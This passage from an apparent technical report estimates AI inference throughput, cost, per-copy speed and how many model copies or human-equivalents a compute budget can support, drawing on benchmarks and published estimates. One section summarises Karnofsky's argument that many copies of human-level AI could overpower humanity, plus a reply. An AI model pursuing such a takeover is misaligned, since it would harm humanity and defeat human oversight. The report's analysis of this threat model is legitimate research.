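| 100,000 tokens | 600 | 88 | 290 | 1.4% |
| 100,000 tokens | 6,000 | 763 | 330 | 1.6% |
| 10,000 tokens | 280 | 16 | 730 | 3.7% |
| 10,000 tokens | 6,000 | 88 | 2,900 | 14% |
| 1,000 tokens | 6,000 | 20 | 12,600 | 63% |

Each copy gets about 42 tokens a second in every row because the memory is full in each case and an H100 takes 24 milliseconds to read all of it. Pope uses the same reasoning to explain why accelerators commonly run at 15 to 20 milliseconds per pass. A shorter pass would leave some of the memory unused, and a longer one would give the chip time to read the same data twice for no benefit.

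Serving a model cheaply therefore takes a much larger cluster than just hosting it. With 100,000 tokens per copy, going from 16 to 88 chips makes each chip about four times as productive, but going from 88 to 763 raises its output by only another 15 percent. An operator with 16 chips pays four to five times as much per token as one with hundreds.

Shrinking the cache changes the result more than adding chips does. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash stores 890 bytes per token, plus a fixed amount for the most recent tokens. If the example model had the same cache design, a copy with 100,000 tokens of context would need roughly as much memory and bandwidth as those in the last row of the table. Twenty H100s could then serve thousands of copies at well over half of peak, before counting attention's arithmetic and communication.

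In practice, operators also choose smaller batches to give users faster answers. Erdil's full model includes the time chips spend exchanging data, which grows with the batch, and assumes customers will pay more for speed. Its result for DeepSeek-V3 is 54 H100s and a batch of only 247, which gives each request 116 tokens a second with the help of a smaller model that drafts tokens in advance. Part of that speed comes from spreading the weights over more chips than are needed to hold them.

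### What happens to cost when requests are few

Patil measured how cost depends on load by renting a server with two H100s and running three open models on it, each at 16-bit and 8-bit precision. Patil sent between one and 200 requests a second, each with 512 input tokens and 256 output tokens, and turned off the reuse of cached text. The cost is the rental price divided by the number of output tokens.

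For the dense Llama 3.1 8B at 16 bits, a million output tokens cost $7.60 at one request a second, $0.79 at ten, $0.37 at 25 and $0.31 at 100. Across all the models, the cost at one request a second was 17.5 to 36.3 times the cost at full load. Patil repeated the tests on A100s and found the same pattern, with ratios of 7 to 11.

The average number of requests in progress equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time each request takes. Based on the response times Patil reports, Llama had fewer than two requests in progress on average at one request a second, and at most about 240 at 25 a second, where the cost was already within 18 percent of its minimum. This fits Erdil's prediction that an H100 needs around 300 requests in progress to use its arithmetic fully, although software overheads could also make the cost level off in this range.

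The cheapest settings were too slow for interactive use. At 100 requests a second, Llama users waited a median of 2.6 seconds for the first token because requests queued. When Patil required 99 percent of requests to start within 0.3 seconds and then take at most 50 milliseconds per token, the lowest cost rose by 13 to 91 percent, depending on the model and number format.

The results also show that active parameters alone don't reliably predict throughput. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 3 billion active parameters and Llama has 8 billion, so arithmetic alone would make Qwen 2.7 times as fast. At 8 bits, Qwen's peak was only 14 percent higher (9,271 output tokens a second against 8,155), and at 16 bits it was 15 percent lower. Patil attributes the shortfall to routing tokens to experts and to the bandwidth that Qwen's 30 billion total parameters take up. The study still suggests that active parameters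 matter more than total parameters for cost at full load, but this is based on a single pair of small models.

To get the utilisation, we multiply these speeds, counting input as well as output tokens, by the FLOP per token and divide by the chip's peak of about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s. At 8 bits it was about 20 percent for Llama, 15 percent for the mixture-of-experts model Mixtral 8x7B and 8 percent for Qwen. The H100 variant in the test has a slightly lower peak, so the true shares are a little higher. The "GPU utilisation" that Nvidia's monitoring tool displays is instead the share of time the chip has any program running. Patil notes that it can be high even when the chip is handling one request at a time.

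### Throughput of current chips

The most widely used comparison of AI hardware is MLPerf, a set of tests run by the industry consortium MLCommons. Its "offline" test gives the system all requests at once, while in its "server" test requests arrive at random and the system must meet limits on response time. MLPerf counts only output tokens.

In the April 2026 round, Nvidia ran DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with the same architecture as DeepSeek-V3, on 288 GB300 chips from its Blackwell Ultra generation. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Sets MLPerf Inference v6.0 Records with Blackwell Ultra Platform* gives 2.49 million tokens a second offline and 1.56 million in the server test, or about 8,700 and 5,400 per chip. Seven months earlier, according to NVIDIA, the same type of chip had reached 5,842 offline and 2,907 in the server test, so better software accounts for much of the gain. NVIDIA's *MLPerf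 Benchmarks* reports further software gains of up to 1.6 times by September 2026, and throughput up to 3.7 times that of the GB300 for the next generation of chips, Vera Rubin.

AMD's MI355X performs close to Nvidia's chips on the tests AMD entered. Eight of them produced 100,282 tokens a second in the Llama 2 70B server test, according to Digital Today. StorageReview's *AMD Instinct MI355X Achieves MLPerf Inference v6.0 Gains* reports that the chip reached 92 to 104 percent of the B300's performance, depending on the test. In the September 2025 round, it was 27 percent faster than the GB200 on the much larger Llama 3.1 405B, according to Wccftech's *MLPerf v5.1 AI Inference Benchmark Showdown*. Companies choose which tests to enter, so MLPerf cannot rank all the chips on one large modern model. In the April round, AMD and Intel competed in different areas from Nvidia, according to The Decoder's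 *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs*.

The best public evidence on Google's chips is a September 2026 test by SemiAnalysis. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) compared Google's Ironwood with Nvidia's B200 and B300 on Qwen3.5 397B at 8 bits, with about 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens per request. At 20 tokens a second per user, Ironwood had about 5 percent higher throughput than either Nvidia chip. Nvidia's chips had higher throughput at most speeds, but Ironwood was often cheaper per token because it costs less to own. Google's engineers had tuned the software for this model, and the comparison left out Nvidia's 4-bit arithmetic, which Ironwood lacks and which would have put Nvidia ahead with some loss of quality.

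| Chip | Model | Test | Tokens/s per chip | Tokens counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB300 | DeepSeek-R1 | MLPerf 2026, offline | 8,700 | Output |
| Nvidia GB300 | DeepSeek-R1 | MLPerf 2026, server | 5,400 | Output |
| AMD MI355X | Llama 2 70B | MLPerf 2026, server | 12,500 | Output |
| AMD MI355X | Llama 3.1 405B | MLPerf 2025, offline | 264 | Output |
| Nvidia GB200 | Llama 3.1 405B | MLPerf 2025, offline | 208 | Output |
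| Google Ironwood | Qwen3.5 397B | InferenceX 2026 | 9,364 | Input and output |
| Nvidia B200 | Qwen3.5 397B | InferenceX 2026 | 8,903 | Input and output |
| Nvidia B300 | Qwen3.5 397B | InferenceX 2026 | 8,925 | Input and output |

The Qwen figures look similar to those for DeepSeek-R1, but roughly eight in nine of the tokens are input tokens, which take much less hardware time to process. Ironwood's 9,364 tokens a second include only about 1,000 output tokens. The Llama 3.1 405B figures understate the work done, because MLPerf's test uses long documents but counts only output tokens.

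Each figure also depends on how fast the operator wants to generate each user's text. In one configuration that SemiAnalysis tested, raising the speed from 25 to 260 tokens a second per user cut throughput from about 5,900 to 200 tokens a second per GPU. The ranking of chips also changes with the workload. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Inference Costs* dashboard compares chips at 50 tokens a second per user. It shows the MI355X costing about the same per token as the B200 on Qwen3.5 with 8,000-token inputs, but 58 percent less on recorded agent sessions. On Kimi K3, the newer B300 costs 40 percent more per token than the B200. Differences that large between closely related chips probably reflect immature software as much as hardware.

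### Utilisation in practice

At these speeds, large mixture-of-experts models use only a small share of the chips' peak arithmetic rates. DeepSeek-R1 has 37 billion active parameters, so each token takes 74 billion FLOP. At 8,700 tokens a second, a GB300 does 6.4 × 10^14 FLOP/s. That is about 13 percent of its 8-bit peak of roughly 5 × 10^15, or 4 percent of its 4-bit peak, which is three times the 8-bit one. According to NVIDIA, chips of the H100's generation reached 1,253 tokens a second offline and 556 in the server test, or 5 and 2 percent of peak. MLCommons did not verify those results. Ironwood reached 7 percent of peak on Qwen3.5, which has about 17 billion active parameters.

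Dense models get more arithmetic per second out of the hardware. An MI355X running Llama 2 70B performs about 1.8 × 10^15 FLOP/s, nearly three times what the GB300 achieves on DeepSeek-R1, although the MI355X and Nvidia's B300 score about the same on the Llama test. The batch formula predicts this difference, since a dense model needs only about 300 simultaneous requests to balance memory reads and arithmetic, while a mixture-of-experts model needs thousands.

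Epoch AI assumes a utilisation of 5 to 30 percent for inference at OpenAI. The benchmarks support the lower half of that range for mixture-of-experts models with short or medium contexts. The percentage depends on whether the peak is for 8-bit or 4-bit numbers. At 5 to 15 percent of its 8-bit peak, an H100 would process 1,000 to 3,000 tokens a second for the example model. With 100,000 tokens of context per copy and a cache of 100 KB per token, bandwidth would limit it to about 330 output tokens a second, even in a cluster of hundreds of chips.

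## Serial speed: how fast one copy can work

A copy has to write its tokens one after another, so running more copies doesn't make any of them finish sooner. An agent that has to write 100,000 tokens needs 42 minutes at 40 tokens a second and less than two minutes at 1,000. To make one copy faster, an operator has to shorten each pass through the model, and adding chips does that only up to a point.

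### Why more chips stop helping

The steps inside a single pass also have to run in order, because each layer needs the output of the previous one. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers of four matrix multiplications each, so it needs 320 multiplications one after another for every token. Several chips can share each multiplication, but they have to add up their partial results, in an exchange called an all-reduce, before the next one can start. Even a very small all-reduce takes time, because a message between two chips takes about a microsecond to arrive.

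Splitting each matrix across chips, known as tensor parallelism, is the main way to speed up a single copy. Pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different chips. This lets a large model fit on chips with little memory, but it doesn't speed up a copy, which still has to go through the layers in order. In a mixture-of-experts model, operators can also put the experts on different chips and send each token's numbers only to the chips that hold its experts. Erdil finds that this expert parallelism needs far less communication than splitting every matrix.

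Message delay is the main reason nobody serves models at ever higher speeds. If messages arrived instantly, an operator could make each copy run four times as fast by using eight times as many chips and splitting each multiplication in half along all three of its dimensions. Total data traffic would only double, so each chip would handle a quarter as much and finish in a quarter of the time. The cost per token would double, and the operator could repeat the step indefinitely. Erdil takes this scaling argument from the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt.

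### The instance size that gives the highest speed

Erdil's basic equation covers a dense model with short texts and assumes that the links between chips have a delay but unlimited bandwidth:

time per token = layers × 4 × 2 × h × (√n − 1) + the larger of p × N ÷ (n × B) and 2 × N × b ÷ (n × C)

Here n is the number of chips and h is the time for one message between neighbouring chips. The second part is the earlier formula for the time per pass, with the reading and arithmetic divided among n chips.

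The first part is the communication time. Each layer requires four exchanges, and each exchange involves about √n chips, because the most efficient split cuts every matrix along both its rows and its columns. If those chips form a ring, adding up the partial results takes √n − 1 successive messages, and sending the total back around the ring takes another √n − 1.

More chips shorten the reading but lengthen the exchanges, so there is an instance size that gives the shortest time per token:

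n* = (p × N ÷ (layers × 4 × h × B)) ^ (2/3)

Llama 3 70B's weights take up 140 GB at 16 bits each, and one H100 would need about 42 milliseconds to read them. With h at 1 microsecond, n* is 26 chips. The table shows the equation's results for other sizes at the ideal batch of 300 requests.

| H100s | Reading the weights | Exchanging results | Tokens/s for each copy | Chip time per token (cheapest = 1) |
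|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21.2 ms | 0.3 ms | 47 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 5.3 ms | 1.2 ms | 155 | 1.2 |
| 16 | 2.7 ms | 1.9 ms | 219 | 1.7 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 234 | 2.6 |
| 64 | 0.7 ms | 4.5 ms | 194 | 7.8 |
| 256 | 0.2 ms | 9.6 ms | 102 | 59 |

Beyond 26 chips, each copy gets slower as well as more expensive. A copy on 16 chips already reaches 94 percent of the maximum speed.

Erdil shows that running a large model at its highest speed costs about three times as much per token as running it at the cheapest setting. With the number of chips that gives the highest speed, exchanging data between chips takes about twice as long as reading the weights from memory, so the chips do useful work for only a third of each pass. For Llama 3 70B the cost is 2.6 times as high, because its fastest instance is fairly small, at 26 chips.

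Erdil calls this result unrealistic because real links between chips have limited bandwidth. Chips exchange more data as the batch grows, so a fast instance has to use a batch well below the ideal size, and each reading of the weights then serves fewer copies. In practice, running fast reduces efficiency by much more than a factor of three.

According to the equation, doubling the memory bandwidth cuts the shortest possible time per token by only about 20 percent, while halving the message delay cuts it by more than a third. The number of layers affects this time more than the model's width does, because every layer adds four exchanges.

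### How close real systems get

In 2024, the fastest provider using Nvidia hardware served Llama 3 70B at about 150 tokens a second, according to Artificial Analysis data cited by Erdil. That is about two-thirds of the 234 tokens a second the equation gives. The equation also implies that a dense model's top speed falls roughly with the square root of its size. Providers served the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 at 400 tokens a second. From that speed, the rule predicts 135 for 70 billion parameters and 56 for 405 billion, close to the speeds providers offered at the time.

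Part of this agreement is luck, as Erdil acknowledges, because the basic equation leaves out several effects that roughly cancel. Erdil's full model adds about 4 microseconds to start each program on the chip and about 7 microseconds of fixed overhead for each exchange. Over 320 steps these add 3.5 milliseconds, almost as much as the whole pass took without them. The maximum for Llama 3 70B falls to 152 tokens a second, even with 8-bit weights. This maximum varies less between chip generations than one might expect. Erdil's model gives 132 tokens a second for the A100 and 105 for its predecessor, the V100, although the V100s need an instance of 102 chips.

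Software overhead is still the main limit on the fastest GPU systems. *Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs?* (Shan, Nishball and Quilici, 2026) examines GLM-5, a Z.ai model with 744 billion parameters, on a server with eight B200s. Stored at 4 bits, the model's active weights are 21 GB, which the eight chips could read 3,047 times a second. At 8 bits the limit would be about 1,500. The best conventional 8-bit results on Nvidia chips were 114 tokens a second with 8,000 input tokens and 136 with 1,000. According to Shan and colleagues, standard serving software launches thousands of small programs, called kernels, one after another, and the chips spend much of their time starting and synchronising them. Memory bandwidth has grown two- to threefold with each generation, but the delay before memory begins to deliver data has not improved.

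A program called TileRT avoids most of the launches by compiling the whole decoding process into one kernel that stays on the chip. At 8-bit precision, it reached 340 tokens a second with 8,000 input tokens and 494 with 1,000. But each eight-chip server handles only one request at a time, and engineers have to adapt the software to each new model design.

Erdil's equation gives only a rough upper limit on speed for the example model, because it was built for dense models. Suppose the model has 60 layers and one copy with 100,000 tokens of context has an instance to itself. Each pass then reads 50 GB of weights and 10 GB of cache, and the instance is fastest with about 18 H100s, close to the 16 an operator would use to hold the model. A pass would take about 2.5 milliseconds, which gives about 390 tokens a second. If 16 H100s instead serve 28 copies, each pass already takes 24 milliseconds,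 so the 1.4 milliseconds of exchanges between GPUs make little difference.

### Drafting tokens in advance

Speculative decoding partly avoids the limit of one token per pass. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass. Checking four tokens takes the large model little more time than writing one, because the chips read the weights and the cache only once.

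Erdil notes that the check produces tokens with exactly the same probabilities as running the large model alone. If the large model gives a drafted token probability P and the small model gave it probability Q, the software accepts the token with probability P ÷ Q, or always if P is larger. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and picks a replacement from the tokens that the large model rates as more likely than the small model did.

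If the software accepts each drafted token with probability a and the draft has g tokens, the average number of tokens per round is:

tokens per round = (1 − a^g) ÷ (1 − a)

With an acceptance rate of a = 0.8 and g = 4 drafted tokens, a round yields 2.95 tokens on average. If a pass of the small model takes a tenth as long as a pass of the large one, the round takes 1.4 times as long as an ordinary pass, so the copy runs 2.1 times as fast. Longer drafts help less and less, because a rejection discards every drafted token after it. At 80 percent acceptance, the average cannot exceed five tokens per round, however long the draft.

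Erdil measured acceptance rates of 70 to 90 percent for pairs of Llama models. In Erdil's full model, using this method with an 80 percent acceptance rate raises the most economical speed of Llama 3.1 405B from 35 to 71 tokens a second and the cost per token by 12 percent. For Llama 3 70B, the speed rises from 69 to 95 tokens a second at almost the same cost. Erdil concludes that the fastest provider of Llama 3 70B in 2024 could not have offered its speed at its price without this method or something similar. The speeds that providers advertise today usually rely on it, so they don't equal the number of passes per second.

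### Chips with the weights in on-chip memory

GPUs keep a model's weights in high-bandwidth memory, which sits next to the processor. Some companies build chips that keep them in SRAM, a much faster kind of memory on the processor itself. The WSE-3, from the US company Cerebras, is a single chip the size of a whole silicon wafer. *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026) reports that it has 44 GB of SRAM with a bandwidth of 21,000 TB/s. An H100 GPU has only about 50 MB of on-chip cache. The WSE-3's SRAM has about 6,300 times the bandwidth of the H100's high-bandwidth memory, but only a little more than half the capacity.

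The example model's weights would fill 23 wafers at 8 bits (1 TB) or 12 at 4 bits. Each copy with 100,000 tokens of context adds 10 GB, so about every four copies need another wafer. Xie, Shan and Chu (2026), in *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4*, estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters and a much more compact cache, needs at least about 20 wafers, and about 40 to serve 256 requests at once. The larger system would cost over $20 million and draw about a megawatt. The CS-4, which Cerebras announced in August 2026, uses the same wafer at twice the clock speed, so it is faster but has no more memory.

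The Groq chips that Nvidia now sells have even less memory. An LP30 holds about 500 MB, so the example model's weights would take 2,000 chips at 8 bits or 1,000 at 4 bits. Nvidia puts up to 256 of these chips in a rack, so the weights would take eight racks at 8 bits or four at 4 bits. Nvidia pairs the chips with its Rubin GPUs, which process the input and share the calculation of each layer with them.

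Cerebras uses pipeline parallelism, with a block of layers on each wafer, because the links between wafers are too slow to split each matrix across wafers. They carry only 150 GB/s, a sixth of what an H100's links carry. Llama 3 70B takes four wafers, and only the small intermediate results pass from one to the next. A single copy therefore uses one wafer at a time, and the operator needs other requests in progress to keep the others busy.

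Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter model from Moonshot AI, is almost exactly the size of the example. Cerebras (2026) reports that Artificial Analysis measured it at 981 tokens a second on Cerebras wafers in May 2026. This was 6.7 times the speed of the next-fastest service, which ran on GPUs, and 23 times that of the median provider. The system used 4-bit weights and speculative decoding. Artificial Analysis tested a private service that Cerebras had prepared for the measurement.

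A speed advantage of 7 to 23 times is far smaller than the 6,300-fold advantage in bandwidth. Once the chips can read the weights almost instantly, nearly all the time goes to the remaining steps, including the sequential multiplications and the transfers between wafers. Groq's earlier chips showed the same pattern. According to Erdil, they had up to 24 times the bandwidth of an H100, but Groq served models only two to three times as fast as the best Nvidia-based provider. The basic equation predicts that they would be 2.9 times as fast.

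### Trading copies for speed

The same chips can run many slow copies or a few fast ones. In Erdil's full model, the fastest setting for DeepSeek-V3 runs a single copy on 14 H100s at 215 tokens a second. That is less than double the speed of the economical setting described earlier, but it takes about 35 times as much chip time per token. In the configuration Shan and colleagues tested, a tenfold increase in speed cut each GPU's output about 30-fold.

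Dean calculates both ends of this trade-off for AI 2027, using 1,000 of the hypothetical 2027 chips and the 10-trillion-parameter model described earlier. Together, the chips have the arithmetic speed of 100,000 H100s and the bandwidth of 200,000 H100s.

At the slow end, each chip hosts one instance and as many copies as its memory can hold. The chip reads 16 TB of weights and caches per pass at 720 TB/s, so it can make 45 passes a second. At the fast end, ten chips share an instance that serves only ten copies. They read 5.3 TB per pass at a combined 7,200 TB/s, so each of the 1,000 copies across all instances gets about 1,350 tokens a second.

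| | Many copies | Fast copies |
|---|---|---|
| Chips per instance | 1 | 10 |
| Copies per instance | 440 | 10 |
| Copies on 1,000 chips | 440,000 | 1,000 |
| Tokens/s for each copy | 45 | 1,350 |
| Tokens/s in total | 19.8 million | 1.35 million |

The fast copies run 30 times as fast, and each token takes about 15 times as much hardware. That is a far better tradeoff than GPUs offer today, mainly because Dean assumes no communication delay between the ten chips. At 1,350 tokens a second, reading 5.3 TB takes all of the 0.74 milliseconds available per token. But the model has 250 layers, so Erdil's equation gives 1,000 exchanges per pass. With a delay of 1 microsecond per message, these would take 4.3 milliseconds and cut the speed to about 200 tokens a second. One chip with ten copies and no exchanges would reach about 140 tokens a second.

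Dean is relatively confident that communication would not change the results much. For this to be true at the fastest speeds, the chips of 2027 would need much shorter communication delays than today's GPUs, or software that lets them do other work during most of the delays. Current large chips don't have shorter delays than GPUs, since Xie and colleagues give 2 to 3 microseconds for a message between CS-4 wafers. Speculative decoding, which Dean's calculation leaves out, could recover a factor of about two in speed.

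The average speed in Dean's scenario is less sensitive to delays between chips. For early 2027, Dean uses 300,000 copies on about 4,000 chips, or 75 copies per chip, with each copy running at 230 tokens a second, which Dean puts at roughly 20 times human thinking speed. With the same cache per copy, reaching this speed takes an instance of about four chips and no delay. Delays of 1 microsecond lower it to about 160 tokens a second. The slow end needs no communication between chips, so its 45 tokens a second depends only on bandwidth and the uncertain size of the cache.

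### Speeds in service in 2026

Providers choose one or more points on this curve, which determine the speeds customers get. In May 2026, Xie and colleagues published measurements made with the router service OpenRouter, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 ran at about 40 tokens a second. Its "fast mode" cost six times as much per token and at first ran at more than 100, but had slowed to about 70 by then. Cerebras cites figures from Artificial Analysis of around 60 tokens a second for Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and 181 for Google's smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash.

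| Model | Service or hardware | Tokens/s for each copy | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | about 40 | Measured |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Fast mode | about 70, earlier over 100 | Measured |
| Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Standard | about 60 | Measured |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Standard | 181 | Measured |
| Kimi K2.6 | Median provider | about 43 | Measured |
| Kimi K2.6 | Fastest GPU-based service | about 146 | Measured |
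| GLM-5 | Eight B200s with TileRT, one request at a time | 340–494 | Measured |
| Kimi K2.6 | Cerebras CS-3 | 981 | Measured |
| Gemma 4 31B | Groq LP30 with Rubin GPUs | 3,400 | Measured |
| Frontier models | Cerebras CS-3 | about 2,000 | Estimate |
| Frontier models | Cerebras CS-4 | about 4,000 | Estimate |

Nvidia reports the Gemma 4 result from an Artificial Analysis test with 100,000-token inputs, and the model has only 31 billion parameters. The two estimates for frontier models come from the August article by Xie and colleagues, who give no measurements to support them. The estimates are two to four times the speed that Artificial Analysis measured for Kimi K2.6 in May. Xie and colleagues also say that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol already runs on Cerebras systems. For Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, they put the realistic speed at about 100 tokens a second per user and the theoretical maximum at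 200, though TileRT has exceeded that on GLM-5 by giving a whole server to one user.

Kimi K2.6 is the best guide to the example model's speed because the two models are nearly the same size. Its speeds suggest that a copy of the example model would run at 40 to 150 tokens a second on ordinary GPU services. Dedicating a server to one copy might raise the speed to several hundred tokens a second, and a system of a dozen or more wafers could reach about 1,000.

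## How many copies a compute budget supports

The number of copies a stock of chips can run depends on its total output and on the speed of each copy:

copies = tokens per second from all the chips ÷ tokens per second for each copy

Researchers have applied this idea to AI developers' clusters, and their estimates range from about a hundred thousand copies to hundreds of millions. Some researchers count copies, while others count human-equivalents, the number of people whose working time the output could replace. One fast copy can amount to many human-equivalents.

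### Reusing the training cluster

Training a model takes far more computation than running it, and a developer can use the same chips for inference once training ends. Holden Karnofsky used this fact in 2022 to argue that AI systems no more capable than people could overpower humanity by outnumbering it. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* assumes that the first human-level system arrives around 2036, takes 10^30 FLOP to train and needs 10^14 FLOP/s to run. The training computation would then be enough to run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 320 million years. The developer could instead run about 320 million copies for a year, a number equal to about 6 percent of the world's working-age population.

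Both inputs come from a report by Ajeya Cotra that estimates the computing needs of future AI systems from biology, mainly the human brain. Karnofsky assumed that each copy needs a tenth of the computing power in the report's central estimate. Using the central estimate with the same training run would give 32 million copies. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a reply to Karnofsky, doubts that people could manage hundreds of millions of new workers who appeared within about a year, or find broad uses for them. It also argues that Karnofsky's conclusion does not require so many.

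Tom Davidson, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-4. He assumed a training run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP over 115 days, which means the cluster performed about 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s. GPT-4's size is unpublished, so he inferred it from the "Chinchilla" rule that developers get the best model from a given training budget by using about 20 tokens of text per parameter. This gives 500 billion parameters and 10^12 FLOP per token. The cluster could then produce 3 million tokens a second, enough for 300,000 copies at 10 tokens a second each.

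The size of the model cancels out of this calculation. Training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as generating one, because the backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward pass. In the time it took to train the model, the chips could therefore generate three times as many tokens as the model read in training:

copies = 3 × training tokens ÷ (training time in seconds × tokens per second for each copy)

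With 10^13 training tokens and 9.9 million seconds, this again gives 300,000 copies. Davidson expected each new generation to have ten times the parameters and ten times the training text, so each model's training cluster could run 3 million copies of GPT-5 or 30 million of GPT-6. Models did not grow in size as expected. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 has 50 to 300 billion active parameters, fewer than Davidson assumed for GPT-4.

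The method also assumes that inference uses the chips as efficiently as training does. Dean assumes that training reaches about 30 percent of the chips' 16-bit peak, which equals 15 percent of an H100's 8-bit peak. For inference with mixture-of-experts models, 15 percent is the top of the range that the benchmarks support, so the true number of copies could be as low as a third of the estimate. But unofficial reports describe GPT-4 as a mixture-of-experts model with 1.76 trillion parameters. If a tenth of those parameters are active, a token takes about a third of the arithmetic Davidson assumed, and the cluster could run about 850,000 copies.

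### Estimates for a 2030 training cluster

For future models, the result depends mostly on whether a token becomes more expensive as training runs grow. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* projects that manufacturers could supply 100 million H100e for training by 2030, with a range of 20 to 400 million. Because power is scarcer than chips, Epoch AI considers about 2 × 10^29 FLOP the largest feasible training run by then. A cluster that completed such a run in 100 days would perform 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP/s. At 10 tokens a second for each copy, it could run these numbers of copies:

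| Assumption about the cost of a token | Copies |
|---|---|
| Grows as fast as training computation, at GPT-3's ratio between the two | 10,000 |
| Grows as fast as training computation, at GPT-4's ratio (all parameters active) | 70,000 |
| Parameters and training text grow equally, as Davidson assumed | 28 million |
| A model 100 times the size of GPT-4, on 100 million H100e | 26 million |
| Stays at the 2024 level | 9 billion |

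The fourth row uses an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, that an H100 running GPT-4 produces about 256 tokens a second. Todd's figure allows for limited memory bandwidth, and the calculation divides it by 100 for the larger model. Across Epoch AI's range for the number of chips, the result would be between 5 and 100 million copies.

The last row scales up OpenAI's output in 2024, roughly 9 million tokens a second. In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, assumed that costs would stay constant because OpenAI's prices had not risen between GPT-3 and GPT-4. He expected that developers would be able to run many millions of copies, perhaps the equivalent of 100 million people.

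The first two rows are the least plausible because the ratio of training compute to running compute has not stayed constant, and was at least six times as high for GPT-4 as for GPT-3. The evidence since 2024 best fits constant compute per token. GPT-5's estimated active parameters are close to the 176 billion that unofficial reports imply for GPT-4, and the leading open models have 16 to 104 billion. But newer models often generate far more tokens for each task, so nine billion copies at constant compute per token would not do the work of nine billion people.

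### Counting the tokens a developer produces

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could deploy with GPT-5 on tasks the model could already do. It calculated OpenAI's daily token output in two ways, then divided by the number of tokens equivalent to one person's working day.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has about 1.1 million H100 equivalents (H100e) in total (90 percent interval: 800,000 to 1.4 million). About 44 percent of these, or 480,000 H100e, run models for users. At 5 to 30 percent utilisation, they perform around 10^25 FLOP a day. At 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, that is enough for roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

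The usage calculation starts with an estimated 4 billion ChatGPT messages a day, extrapolated from the June 2025 figure of 2.6 billion. At 4,000 tokens per message, that comes to 16 trillion tokens, and Epoch AI adds a quarter for customers who connect their own software to the model. The total of 20 trillion is within the range from the hardware calculation, and Epoch AI combines the two estimates into a median of 19 trillion tokens a day. For comparison, Google reported 980 trillion tokens a month in July 2025, or a little over 30 trillion a day, though companies may count input and output differently.

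The hardware figure is what the chips could produce, while the usage figure of 19 trillion is what customers requested. If the chips had spare capacity, the usage figure would understate how much work OpenAI could do.

### Converting tokens into human work

Epoch AI's first conversion uses an estimate that people think in words at about 380 a minute. Eight hours of thinking then comes to 182,000 words, or about 240,000 tokens. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives 80 million workers. This assumes a GPT-5 token is worth as much as a token of human thought.

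The second conversion uses tasks from METR, an organisation that tests how long a task AI systems can complete, where length is the time a skilled person needs. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on software tasks that take people an hour. At that rate, an eight-hour day of work takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI's output equals the work of 2.4 million to 24 million people.

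Epoch AI combines the two conversions into a median estimate of 7 million, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. It uses both because the ratio of AI tokens to human tokens varies widely by task. For example, GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a person would use thinking about it, but it needs several times more tokens than a person for the METR tasks.

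Other analysts use different rates for human work. The table converts them all to tokens per second of working time.

| Basis for one human-equivalent | Tokens/s |
|---|---|
| Average typing speed (52 words a minute) | 1.2 |
| Inner monologue, Aschenbrenner | 1.7 |
| Average reading speed (238 words a minute) | 5.3 |
| Thinking speed, Epoch AI | 8.4 |
| Writing, thinking and speaking combined, Davidson | 10 |
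| Thinking speed, Dean (10 words a second) | 13 |
| GPT-5's tokens on METR tasks, Epoch AI | 28–280 |

The rates based on human speech and thought span a factor of 11, and the METR conversion is 3 to 33 times as high as Epoch AI's thinking speed. The METR conversion is better for software work because it measures how many tokens a model uses to finish a task. But it covers only tasks the model can finish, and more tokens can't make up for an ability the model lacks. Counting failed attempts would also raise the number of tokens per completed task.

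On 16 H100s, 28 copies of the example model, each with 100,000 tokens of context, together produce about 1,200 tokens a second, or 100 million a day. By the same conversions, that matches the daily thinking of about 420 people, or the daily software work of 13 to 130 people if the model used as many tokens as GPT-5 did on METR's tasks.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an AI safety research project from April 2026 in which nine agents worked in parallel for a total of 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000. They closed 97 percent of a measured performance gap, while two human researchers closed 23 percent in a week. Nine agents running without breaks would finish 800 hours of work in less than four days. Assuming the researchers worked 40-hour weeks, the agents spent about ten hours for every human hour. The project had a numerical score to improve,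 which favours workers who can test many ideas quickly.

The number of human-equivalents also depends on the tools a task requires. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?*, a March 2026 post on the personal blog 01.me, suggests that an agent writing code or reports produces 10 to 100 times as much as a person working without AI, but gives no measurements for this. For work that involves clicking through desktop software, the post puts an agent's output at or below one person's, and cites research in which agents took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as people.

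### Dividing by the computing power of a brain

Older estimates often divide a developer's computing power by that of the human brain instead of counting tokens. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is, more likely than not, enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does, given the right software. He warned that this software might be very hard to create. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes considers 10^14 FLOP/s a better guess, which would allow ten times as many copies.

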